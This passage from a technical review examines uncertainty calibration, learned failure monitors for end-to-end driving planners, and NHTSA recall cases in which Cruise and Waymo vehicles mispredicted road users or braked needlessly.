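| η = 5 m, ρ = 5%, robust optimization | 33.1 | 94.1% | 99.9% |

Coverage recovers, but the circle grows to between 2.2 and 3.3 times its original area for every vehicle, including those that go straight.

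Long and colleagues state that all of these corrections need the budget as an input, and they list estimating it from data as an open problem. In their data, the 90th percentiles for straight and turning vehicles differ by 9.5 m, so a budget that assumes nothing shifts by more than 8 m is too small. The 8 m correction still reached its target because the allowance for an unlucky calibration set added nearly 3 m. Choosing a sensible budget takes some knowledge of how large the errors on turns are, and an engineer with enough recorded turns to know that could calibrate on them directly and get a radius of about 30 m.

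### A separate radius for each maneuver

An alternative is to calibrate each group separately. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026), a robotics paper, describes Mondrian conformal prediction, a general method that computes one threshold per group and guarantees the target coverage within each. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) applies this idea to groups defined by maneuver type, road segment and degree of vehicle degradation. To save data, the method trains one model on everything and splits only the calibration set. Each group still needs enough calibration cases of its own, so a target of 99.9 percent would take about 3,000 recorded cases of every maneuver.

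In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated separately for four kinds of nuPlan scenario, using eight-second forecasts from a learned predictor called GameFormer. The table shows results for a 90 percent target, with the area averaged over the time steps.

| Scenario | Coverage | Region (m²) |
|---|---|---|
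| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 |
| "Roundabout" (pickup and drop-off areas) | 92.8% | 118 |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 |

The region at intersections was seven times as large as in normal driving, which a single radius would hide. Raising the target to 95 percent roughly doubled the intersection region, to 1,313 m². Coverage was close to the target except in normal driving, where the regions were larger than necessary. The study doesn't test a single calibration for all scenarios, so it doesn't measure the benefit of calibrating each one separately.

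Its definition of coverage is also generous, because a case counts as covered if the true path stays inside the region around any one predicted path for the whole eight seconds. Like minADE, this gives credit for a predicted path that the planner could not have picked beforehand.

Separate calibration works only if the car making the forecast knows which group applies at that moment. It can tell from the map whether another vehicle is at an intersection, but often not whether that vehicle is about to turn. For the car at the T-junction that gives no signal, the planner would have to use the largest radius among the maneuvers it cannot rule out.

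Engineers also cannot solve the problem by making the groups ever smaller until each case has its own guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, discuss why exact coverage for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) summarizes the result for continuous inputs such as speed and position. A method that guaranteed such coverage for every possible distribution would have to return a region too large to be informative.

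### One circle cannot flag anything

A fixed radius cannot flag which forecasts are likely to fail, because every forecast gets the same 24 m, whether the vehicle is parked or entering a junction.

The regions can vary between cases if the calibration divides each error by the spread predicted for that case. If the 90th percentile of the divided errors is 2.5, a car with a predicted spread of 1 m gets a radius of 2.5 m, and one with a spread of 4 m gets 10 m. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies a conformal step to predicted covariances, which describe the size, shape and direction of the spread. This brought coverage on highway data close to the 95 percent target.

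A planner could flag any vehicle whose region exceeds a certain size, but this can miss failures even when average coverage is good. The conformal step multiplies every spread by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the predictor ranks vehicles by uncertainty. If the predictor forecasts that a turning car will go straight, with a spread of only 1 m, that car still gets one of the smallest regions on the road.

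### A planner that trusts the spread

Some planners use predicted distributions directly, without any flag. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, built one that keeps the automated car out of an ellipse around each predicted position of every nearby vehicle, with extra room for the size of the two cars. The engineer chooses the probability p that the ellipse should contain the other vehicle. For a round bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ellipse is a circle:

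radius = σ × √(−2 ln(1 − p))

At p = 90 percent, the circle's radius is 2.15σ. If the real spread is twice the predicted one, the circle contains the vehicle only 44 percent of the time. If the real spread is half the predicted one, the circle contains the vehicle 99.99 percent of the time, but it is larger than necessary, so the automated car gives way to vehicles that would not have been in its path.

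The researchers paired this planner with two closely related predictors and compared them in nuPlan's simulator. Trajectron++ receives each road user's movements. HAICU also receives the perception system's probabilities for what each road user is, for instance a car or a cyclist. A constant-velocity forecast with a fixed small spread served as the baseline. These are the results for eight-second forecasts:

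| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Progress, compared with the human driver | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision (s) | 1.19 | 2.52 | 1.69 |
| Final error of the closest path (m) | 10.2 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

HAICU led to the best driving score even though its predicted paths were the least accurate. Its lead over Trajectron++ is larger than the margin of error, but its lead over the constant-velocity baseline is not. The car also kept more distance in time from other vehicles with HAICU than with the baseline, but made less progress. The study reports no collision rates.

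The calibration errors in the bottom row don't support Shah and colleagues' claim that HAICU succeeded because it was better calibrated. The errors are practically the same, and with three-second forecasts HAICU's was slightly worse than Trajectron++'s (0.19 against 0.17). The claim relies on the negative log-likelihood, which also reflects accuracy, and on low entropy, which only means that the forecasts are narrow. NuPlan doesn't supply class probabilities either, so HAICU ran without the input that was supposed to set it apart. The comparison shows that this planner's performance depends heavily on the choice of predictor, and that displacement error is a poor guide to that choice.

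A second experiment is better evidence about calibration because it changes only the spread. The researchers multiplied every predicted covariance by a factor before passing it to the planner. The width of the ellipse scales with the square root of that factor, so a factor of 1/4 halves the width and a factor of 5 makes the ellipse about 2.2 times as wide.

| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
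|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU, driving score | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| HAICU, progress | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Trajectron++, driving score | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Spreads that were too wide made the driving worse with both predictors. Narrower spreads let the HAICU car get further along its route, and Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU's original forecasts were too cautious. Narrowing the spreads should also make the driving less safe, and time to collision did drop from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds when they were scaled by 1/4. But it also dropped when the spreads were widened, and its standard errors are 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, so we can't reliably estimate the loss of safety from the table.

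Rescaling never brought Trajectron++ close to HAICU. In one scene shown in the paper, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a car behind would turn right, so its ellipses were in the wrong place. Multiplying the spread can cover a maneuver the predictor missed only by making the region so large that it also blocks other paths.

### A robot among pedestrians

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) reports collision rates from a test with pedestrians instead of cars. A simulated robot with a radius of 20 cm and a top speed of 3 m/s had to cross crowds recorded at four locations. Its planner used forecasts of where the people would walk, limited the predicted probability of a collision and kept a minimum distance.

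The researchers wanted to calibrate the predictors during training. They object that conformal prediction uses up scarce data and, as a correction applied afterward, does not improve the forecasts. Their loss starts from the squared ratio of error to predicted spread, d². If a two-dimensional bell curve is right, the share of cases with d² below any value t is

1 − e^(−t/2)

The loss penalizes the average gap between this curve and the observed shares, and a separate term penalizes the error in the predicted position. Ordinary training left some large gaps. For example, the regions predicted by DSTIGCN at the ETH location should have contained 86 percent of pedestrians but contained only about half. With the new loss, they contained about 79 percent.

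For each location, the team trained each of four predictors with both the ordinary and the new loss, which gives 16 comparisons over 268 crossing scenarios. The averages below weight the comparisons equally.

| | Ordinary loss | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 83.1% | 86.3% |
| Robot hit a pedestrian | 15.3% | 12.6% |
| Navigation time, relative | 100 | 111 |
| Path length, relative | 100 | 104 |

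Collisions became less frequent in 10 of the 16 comparisons and more frequent in five. The clearest gain was with the predictor Social-STGCNN at the UNIV location, where the collision rate fell from 29 to 15 percent and navigation time rose by about 1 percent. With DSTIGCN at ETH, the collision rate fell from 20 to 9 percent, but the average position error nearly tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 m, and the robot took twice as long to cross. Larger uncertainty regions made the robot go around people or wait for them.

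Single comparisons are weak evidence because ETH has only 44 scenarios, so a drop from 20 to 9 percent there means about five fewer collisions. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues find that success tends to improve when calibration improves a lot, which fits most of the cases. But retraining also changed the predicted positions, and they tuned the training settings for the new loss while keeping the published settings for the old one, so calibration is probably not the only cause of the gains.

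The 11 percent increase in navigation time is not an estimate for road traffic. A small robot can stop or sidestep almost anywhere, whereas a car that waits in a junction blocks others and may be hit from behind. The pedestrians were also recorded without the robot present, so they could not step aside for it.

Calibration also got worse in new places, much as the conformal radius became less reliable on turns. When the team trained DSTIGCN on three locations and tested it on the fourth, the average calibration error with the new loss was 0.152, up from 0.056 in familiar places. That is worse than ordinary training in familiar places (0.109) but better than ordinary training in unfamiliar ones (0.196). The team did not repeat the robot crossings with these predictors.

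## An audit of failure monitors for end-to-end driving

A second network trained on recorded errors, like the error module of Wiederer and colleagues, can also warn of failure. Many such monitors use the driving model's internal features, the numbers it computes between input and output, because these may show difficulties that don't appear in the output. Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this idea in a September 2026 preprint. Internal features did predict failures, but a monitor given only the car's state and its planned path predicted them better.

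### A planner that starts from camera images

The main test used VAD, an end-to-end planner that works from camera images. VAD converts the images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features describing the surroundings from above. It then finds the other road users and the lanes, and summarizes how they affect the car in 512 numbers, called the planning features. It uses these to compute six future positions for the car over three seconds, following a command such as "turn left".

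The researchers ran VAD on nuScenes recordings. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path, or if it hit a road user that the human's path avoided. By this definition, 1,606 of the 5,119 validation frames (31.37 percent) were failures.

Many of these failures are probably harmless. A plan that follows the human's route exactly, but at 45 km/h instead of 50, has an average error of 2.4 m and counts as a failure. Speed and timing seem to cause most of the error. Three seconds ahead, the plan was off by more than 1 m along the road in 79.2 percent of the frames eligible for this comparison, but by more than 1 m sideways in only 31.5 percent.

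### Three kinds of monitor

The first kind of monitor measures novelty, like Wiederer and colleagues' novelty module for motion prediction. It compresses VAD's image or bird's-eye-view features to 128 numbers and fits a mixture of bell curves to the compressed features from the training scenes.

The second is a small network that learns to predict failures from the planning features. The third is the same kind of network with only 24 inputs: nine numbers for the car's current state, three for the command and twelve for the planned positions. A combined version receives these 24 numbers and the planning features.

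The researchers trained the monitors and set their alarm thresholds on training scenes only, and used the validation scenes for the final test. They kept all frames from one scene in the same group. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a monitor trained on one and tested on the next could score well just by recognizing the scene. However, VAD had probably been trained on the same training scenes. Its errors there were likely smaller than on new drives, so the monitors may have learned from somewhat unrepresentative failures.

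| Information the monitor receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of front-camera features | 0.500 |
| Novelty of bird's-eye-view features | 0.526 |
| State and command | 0.753 |
| Planned path and command | 0.815 |
| Planning features | 0.844 |
| State, planned path and command | 0.900 |
| State, planned path, command and planning features | 0.890 |

The novelty scores perform at or near chance. The planning features beat the state alone and the path alone, so using only one of them as a baseline would have suggested that internal access helps. The state and path perform much better together, probably because each is hard to interpret without the other. A path that covers 15 m in three seconds is ordinary for a car moving at 5 m/s but implies hard braking for one at 12 m/s.

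Adding the 512 planning features makes the monitor slightly worse. VAD computes the path from those features and the command, so the path contains nothing about the scene that they lack. But the path is a much shorter summary, which a small network can learn from more easily. This kind of monitor therefore gained nothing from internal access, though Advani and co-authors accept that a more elaborate one might.

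### Removing the riskiest fifth

To see what an AUROC of 0.900 means in practice, suppose an engineer flags and removes the 1,024 validation frames with the highest scores, which are 20 percent of the total, and keeps the other 4,095. With the state-and-path monitor, the failure rate falls from 31.37 percent across all frames to 17.05 percent among those kept. The kept frames still contain 698 failures, and the flagged frames contain the other 908. The other values in the table follow from the published failure rates in the same way.

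| Monitor | Failure rate after removal | Failures caught | Failures missed | Flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning features | 20.00% | 787 (49%) | 819 (51%) | 23% |
| State, path and command | 17.05% | 908 (57%) | 698 (43%) | 11% |
| All of these | 17.61% | 885 (55%) | 721 (45%) | 14% |

The monitor missed 43 percent of failures, mostly because it could raise only 1,024 flags. With 1,606 failures, even a perfect score would have missed 582. The monitor missed 116 more than that because 116 of its flags were false alarms.

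The share of false alarms is low because failures are common in this test. If only one frame in 100 failed and the monitor performed equally well, about 85 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

### Why novelty works for lane maps

The audit's second task used LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. A prediction counts as a failure if its lanes are on average more than 0.5 m from the real ones. This is measured by the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, taken in both directions.

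| Information the monitor receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of camera features | 0.636 to 0.679 |
| Novelty of bird's-eye-view features | 0.729 |
| Camera and bird's-eye-view features, trained monitor | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes, trained monitor | 0.825 |
| All of these, trained monitor | 0.811 |

Novelty is associated with larger errors in lane maps. At its chosen threshold, the bird's-eye-view novelty score flagged 15.9 percent of the frames, and their average lane error was 0.66 m, compared with 0.47 m for the rest.

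The difference from VAD most likely comes from the kind of error. A lane has a definite position, so the map is wrong when the network misinterprets the scene, which happens more easily in unusual scenes. VAD's failures depend largely on what one human driver chose to do, such as how quickly to pull away from a traffic light, and that can be hard to predict even on a familiar street.

Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers summarized the features. For VAD, they averaged the bird's-eye view over the whole area, which removes information about where things are. For LaneSegNet, the best novelty score kept four quadrants separate, and the weakest used whole-image averages. The 0.500 result for VAD is therefore weaker evidence against novelty scores than it seems.

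As with VAD, adding internal features to the output monitor brought no clear gain. The researchers also trained the two monitors separately and combined their scores. After removing the riskiest 20 percent of frames, the failure rate was 32.78 percent with the combined score and 32.86 percent with the output monitor alone.

The lane test can count a map as correct even when the map leaves out a lane, which is a serious failure, because the test averages only over predicted lanes that it can match to real ones.

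### Turning and driving straight

A monitor that receives the planned path has an advantage when the failure label is calculated from that path. Advani's team therefore repeated the VAD test with other definitions of failure. The last two definitions in the table depend on the positions of other road users or the road edge, which the state-and-path monitor does not receive.

| Failure | Planning features | State, path and command | All of these |
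|---|---|---|---|
| Average error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m off sideways after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading off by more than 10° in the last second | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touches the road boundary when the human's path doesn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The planning features are never clearly the best, even in the last two rows. Every monitor is much weaker in those rows, which cover the failures closest to an accident.

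The high heading scores are mostly an artifact of turning. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor gets a high AUROC if it can distinguish turns from straight roads. A hypothetical set of 1,000 frames shows how large this effect can be.

| | Heading failure | Correct | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Turning | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A score of 1 for every turn and 0 for every other frame has an AUROC of 0.84 on these frames. Its AUROC on the turns alone is 0.5, because the 50 good turns and the 50 bad ones all get the same score.

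In the audit, the driving command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where most heading failures occur, every monitor was near chance. Performance dropped less for sideways errors, with the best monitor reaching an AUROC of about 0.70 on strongly curved paths. The failure rate rose from 24.7 percent on nearly straight paths to 52.5 percent on strongly curved ones.

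A monitor that flags every turn gives the planner no new information, because the driving system already has information about upcoming turns. The flags could justify driving all turns more slowly, but an engineer could write that rule without a monitor. Differences in speed may have similarly inflated the main result, as they may have in the Tsinghua tests. Evaluations of failure monitors should therefore also report results within groups of similar maneuvers and speeds.

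### Learning to predict errors

The idea of training one network to predict another's errors came largely from computer vision. Advani's team traces it to 2016 work by Daftry and colleagues on vision systems that predict their own failures, and to Yoo and Kweon's 2019 method for predicting a network's loss from its internal features. In 2020, Kuhn and colleagues applied learned prediction to automated driving without access to the driving system's internals. They used the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects to predict disengagements, in which the automated system hands over control.

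In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability a classifier gave to the true class, which might improve on ordinary confidence. If a classifier gives a left turn 0.9 and a right turn 0.1, its confidence is 0.9 whichever way the car goes, but the probability it gave to the true class is 0.9 if the car turns left and 0.1 if it turns right. This probability separates right answers from wrong ones far better than confidence does, because it can never exceed 0.5 when the answer is wrong. It has to be estimated because the true class isn't known in advance.

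In this way, a learned monitor could catch some of the confident errors that an uncertainty score misses, though not at the T-junction, where the same scene can lead to either outcome.

### RiskMonitor and the other road users

The closest precedent to the VAD audit is RiskMonitor. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents it for VAD and three other end-to-end planners. RiskMonitor predicts whether the planned path will come within 1 m of where another road user actually goes over the next three seconds. About 7 to 8 percent of the nuScenes validation frames meet that criterion, although the recorded cars did not crash.

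One version, RiskMonitor-T, uses only internal features for the plan and for each other road user. RiskMonitor-G also uses the distances between the planned path and the path the planner predicts for each road user. The researchers compared both versions with a simple rule that checks whether those paths come too close, and with standard uncertainty scores, which the audit did not test.

| Score | UniAD, AUROC | VAD, AUROC |
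|---|---|---|
| Spread of planned end points, five-network ensemble | 0.599 | 0.627 |
| Spread of planned end points, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.640 | – |
| Rule applied to the predicted paths | 0.786 | 0.716 |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.824 | 0.851 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 | 0.907 |

Ensemble spread was a good predictor of when a simulated car would leave an empty road, but here it predicts failures barely better than chance. It measures how much the five networks disagree about where the car itself should go, and they can all agree on a path that another car is about to cross.

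Adding predicted distances to the internal features improved the ranking on all four planners, which fits the audit's finding that outputs are very informative. But Xiong and colleagues did not train a monitor on the distances alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the internal features are still needed once the monitor has the distances.

RiskMonitor-T's score of 0.851 on VAD also raises doubt about the audit's conclusion that internal access adds nothing. The audit's monitors, including one that used VAD's features for 32 road users, scored only about 0.70 on a similar failure, coming within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the two definitions differ in detail and 12.8 percent of the audit's frames failed, compared with 7.7 percent of RiskMonitor's. Still, a gap this large suggests that the audit's monitors failed to use some of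 the useful information in the features. The audit's conclusion matters most for near-collisions, and that is also where it is least secure.

Even RiskMonitor-G raises too many false alarms for a car in traffic. Xiong and colleagues joined consecutive alarms into single events and counted a warning as correct if a near-collision followed within three seconds. The monitor caught 34 to 54 percent of the near-collisions, depending on the planner, when they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 percent when they allowed one every 30 seconds. The validation drives total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

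A monitor that reads a planner's features can also miss the objects that the planner misses. In 11 to 21 percent of the near-collisions, the planner had not detected the other object. With a threshold that flagged 10 percent of the harmless frames, RiskMonitor-G caught 79 percent of UniAD's near-collisions with detected objects but only 17.5 percent of those with undetected ones. On VAD it caught 70 and 75 percent, respectively, so VAD's features seem to contain some information about objects that its detector missed. A monitor limited to the planned path would not have that information.

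### REDOUBT combines novelty and risk

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps both novelty and learned risk, and treats a plan as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain. A confident plan in an unfamiliar scene therefore counts as unsafe, which is meant to catch failures that a risk score alone would miss.

For novelty, REDOUBT uses flow matching, which learns a smooth motion that carries random points to the positions of the training scenes in the planner's feature space. Running this motion backward from a new scene gives its likelihood. The risk part needs examples of bad plans, which are scarce, so Wang and colleagues generate labels from geometry:

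1. They cover the car with circles of radius R and follow them along the planned path.
2. At each step they measure the distance d from each circle's center to the nearest obstacle or road edge.
3. If d is smaller than R, they add a penalty of e^(R − d) − 1 for an obstacle or R − d for a road edge.
4. A path with an average penalty above a set limit counts as a violation, and a network learns to predict violations.

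With R = 1.5 m, an obstacle at 1.4 m adds 0.11 and one at 0.5 m adds 1.72, so deep overlaps count far more than shallow ones. The final risk score combines the predicted violation with how highly the planner scored its chosen path relative to the alternatives.

Wang and colleagues report that both parts outperformed earlier methods on nuPlan. But because the system flags a plan when either part does, false alarms add up. If each part independently flags 10 percent of good plans, the system flags 19 percent of them. The extra false alarms are worthwhile only if novelty catches failures that the risk score misses. The audit's novelty scores were nearly useless for VAD, which is some reason to doubt this, though the audit used a simpler density model and did not test a deliberate change of city or weather.

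### When the car follows its own plan

The VAD audit is an open-loop test, so the recorded car follows the human driver's path whatever the planner proposes. Small planning errors can't grow, and other drivers never react to them. The car's state is also unusually informative in nuScenes. The audit cites earlier work in which a network given only the car's own motion planned about as well on this dataset as networks with cameras. The state-and-path monitor may therefore do well partly because it was tested on nuScenes.

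In a closed-loop test, the car follows its own plan in a simulator, which plays out the consequences. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on the internal features of three planners in the CARLA simulator to predict collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route within the next two seconds. The table shows results when the monitor falsely flags 5 percent of the frames with no failure ahead. The last column is calculated from published averages that count a missed failure as zero warning.

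| Planner | AUROC | AUROC, changes in recent plans and controls | Failures caught | Average warning when caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 50% | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 73% | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71% | 1.7 s |

A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.3 seconds to stop, so a typical warning comes too late for the car to avoid an obstacle by braking. The warning could still make the impact much less severe, since 1.5 seconds of braking slows the car to about 18 km/h.

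Thresholds from the original routes worked fairly well on new ones. On 220 new routes, the monitors flagged 2.7 to 6.4 percent of harmless frames and caught 69 to 72 percent of failures. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, they caught 50 to 68 percent of failures.

These results seem to favor internal features, but only over a score that summarizes how much recent plans and controls have changed and was not trained on failures. Liang and colleagues did not train the baseline that won in the audit, a monitor based on the car's state and planned path. Their tests suggest such a monitor might do well. On DriveTransformer, a monitor that used only the features describing the car's own motion and plan caught as many failures as the full one, and removing those features cut the share of failures caught from 50 to 31 percent.

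Xiong and colleagues also let the alarm stop the car. In a simulator that builds dangerous scenes from real recordings, UniAD collided in 63.9 percent of runs without a monitor. Braking to a standstill at the first alarm reduced that to 23.7 percent with RiskMonitor-G and 33.3 percent with the simple rule. The collision rate with stationary obstacles fell from 36.6 to 0.6 percent, but with oncoming vehicles it was still 55.6 percent, down from 85.2.

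Every scene in that test is dangerous, so the test doesn't penalize unnecessary stops, and a car that braked immediately in every run might also have done well. The alarm thresholds flagged between 6 and 20 percent of the harmless planning steps in the scenes used to set them. At such rates, a car that stopped at every alarm could hardly drive in ordinary traffic.

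## Misses and false alarms on public roads

Automated cars on public roads have hit vehicles whose movements their software predicted wrongly, and have braked or stopped without need. Companies and investigators have published accounts of both, but these rarely include an uncertainty score from the moment of the error. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the software gave a wrong prediction high confidence, or flagged it as uncertain but the car kept going. The accounts therefore show the possible consequences of misses and false alarms, but can't be used to measure how well uncertainty scores warn of errors.

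Recall reports are also a biased sample, because companies usually file them after a crash, a run of traffic violations or pressure from a regulator. If a car flags a doubtful forecast and slows down without incident, the event does not appear in public records, and neither does most needless braking.

### A bus and a towed pickup

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise explained the error in a recall filing to the US vehicle safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (NHTSA, 2023). The car's sensors picked up both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. Once the bus was in the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear section with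 it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

A forecast that depends on seeing part of a vehicle should become less certain the longer that part stays hidden from the sensors. Cruise did not report whether its software computed an uncertainty score. A monitor that checks each new observation against the forecast, as Farid and colleagues' cost detector does, might have raised an alarm once the gap to the bus shrank faster than predicted, but the bus was already close by then.

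Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a similar problem in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backward and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane on the right, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

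Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), attributes the error to the pickup's steered rear axle, which kept the pickup from lining up behind the tow truck. Waymo (2024) also blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The filing does not give the software's predicted path or state whether either Waymo car slowed, but it does state that both collisions happened at low relative speed. Neither Waymo car had riders, and nobody was injured.

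Cars in a fleet share their software, so a scene that misleads one can mislead the next, as happened in the second collision. But because the pickup stayed at the same odd angle, its actual movement probably differed from the forecast repeatedly. A monitor that accumulates forecast errors, such as CUSUM, is designed to detect such repeated errors, if it has enough time before the collision.

The federal recall form has a field for any warning that can occur, such as a noise or a dashboard light in an ordinary car. Cruise and Waymo both entered "NR", for "not reported", so the forms don't show whether their software had an internal warning.

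### Cars that stopped and then moved off

A wrong prediction can also override a correct decision to stop. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Afterward, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights drove on too soon. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software had wrongly identified the car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the path.

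In the first known case, the car slowed to 5 mph and then continued while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions from this behavior. Its fix prioritizes staying stopped for the school bus over getting out of the way, so the car no longer has to predict correctly whether it is blocking the bus. The fix may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, and most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to the Reuters report *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times.

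Waymo also recalled software in November 2026 because of a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports, from the recall filing, that the car stopped when an officer signaled it to. Cross-traffic then temporarily hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

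Cruise's software kept relying on the bus's forward motion after the bus slowed. In the Waymo collision, the car stopped obeying a signal that was still in force. A rule to be more cautious whenever an important object disappears from view might have helped in both cases. But objects disappear constantly in city traffic, so the rule would cause many needless delays.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. The first recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In these cases the cars failed to recognize a hazard or give it enough weight, rather than wrongly forecasting another road user's path, but the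 failures pose the same problem for a warning based on predictive uncertainty.

Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. An uncertainty score might help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second, where the software may recognize the zone correctly and still drive into it. The filing describes the cars as driving "at speed" in the zones, so they evidently did not slow down enough.

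Waymo's remedy includes better recognition of construction zones and a lower speed whenever the software detects that the car may be in one. Engineers can set a fairly low threshold for slowing down, because slowing for a few stray cones does much less harm than stopping on a freeway. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. All its driverless cars had the new software by June 29.

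Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that in its second recall over the problem (NHTSA report 26E-086), Waymo listed eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software again on November 6 so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. Wilkins quotes an official description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

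According to published accounts of the November recall, cars entered a closed lane and kept driving. The accounts do not give the cars' speeds, so it is unclear whether any of them slowed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

The incidents show that the earlier remedy did not eliminate the problem, but not whether the remedy reduced it. Determining that would require the number of closed lanes the cars encountered before and after the update, including those they avoided.

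Slowing down is also not always enough. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross. It slowed but kept going, and the flooded section turned out to be impassable. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for such hazards on faster roads. The car responded too weakly to a hazard it had correctly detected, so a better uncertainty score alone would not have solved the problem. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if the risk of flooding was higher.

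### Braking that can cause a crash

False alarms can cause collisions too. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise after three of its cars braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind and were then rear-ended. All three had a human safety driver on board.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes of unexpected braking: the software wrongly predicted the path of a road user close behind, the road user was so close that the sensors became less precise, or the software responded to an unrelated, supposed danger ahead. Suppose a cyclist is about to pass the car on the left, but the software predicts that the cyclist will cut in front. If the car brakes, it may cause a collision that keeping its speed would have avoided.

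NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024. The agency had examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a cyclist, pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). That is about one crash per 760 events, but it is not the crash rate of false alarms, because NHTSA selected the events by measures such as how hard the car braked, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". Some of the braking may have prevented a crash.

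Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related to the defect. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to close the investigation. It had argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and that software updates had reduced the rate further. Even if that is right, comparing braking rates doesn't show how often the braking was necessary. To measure false alarms, someone would have to review each braking event, or a random sample, and judge what would have happened without the braking.

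### Requests for help in a power cut

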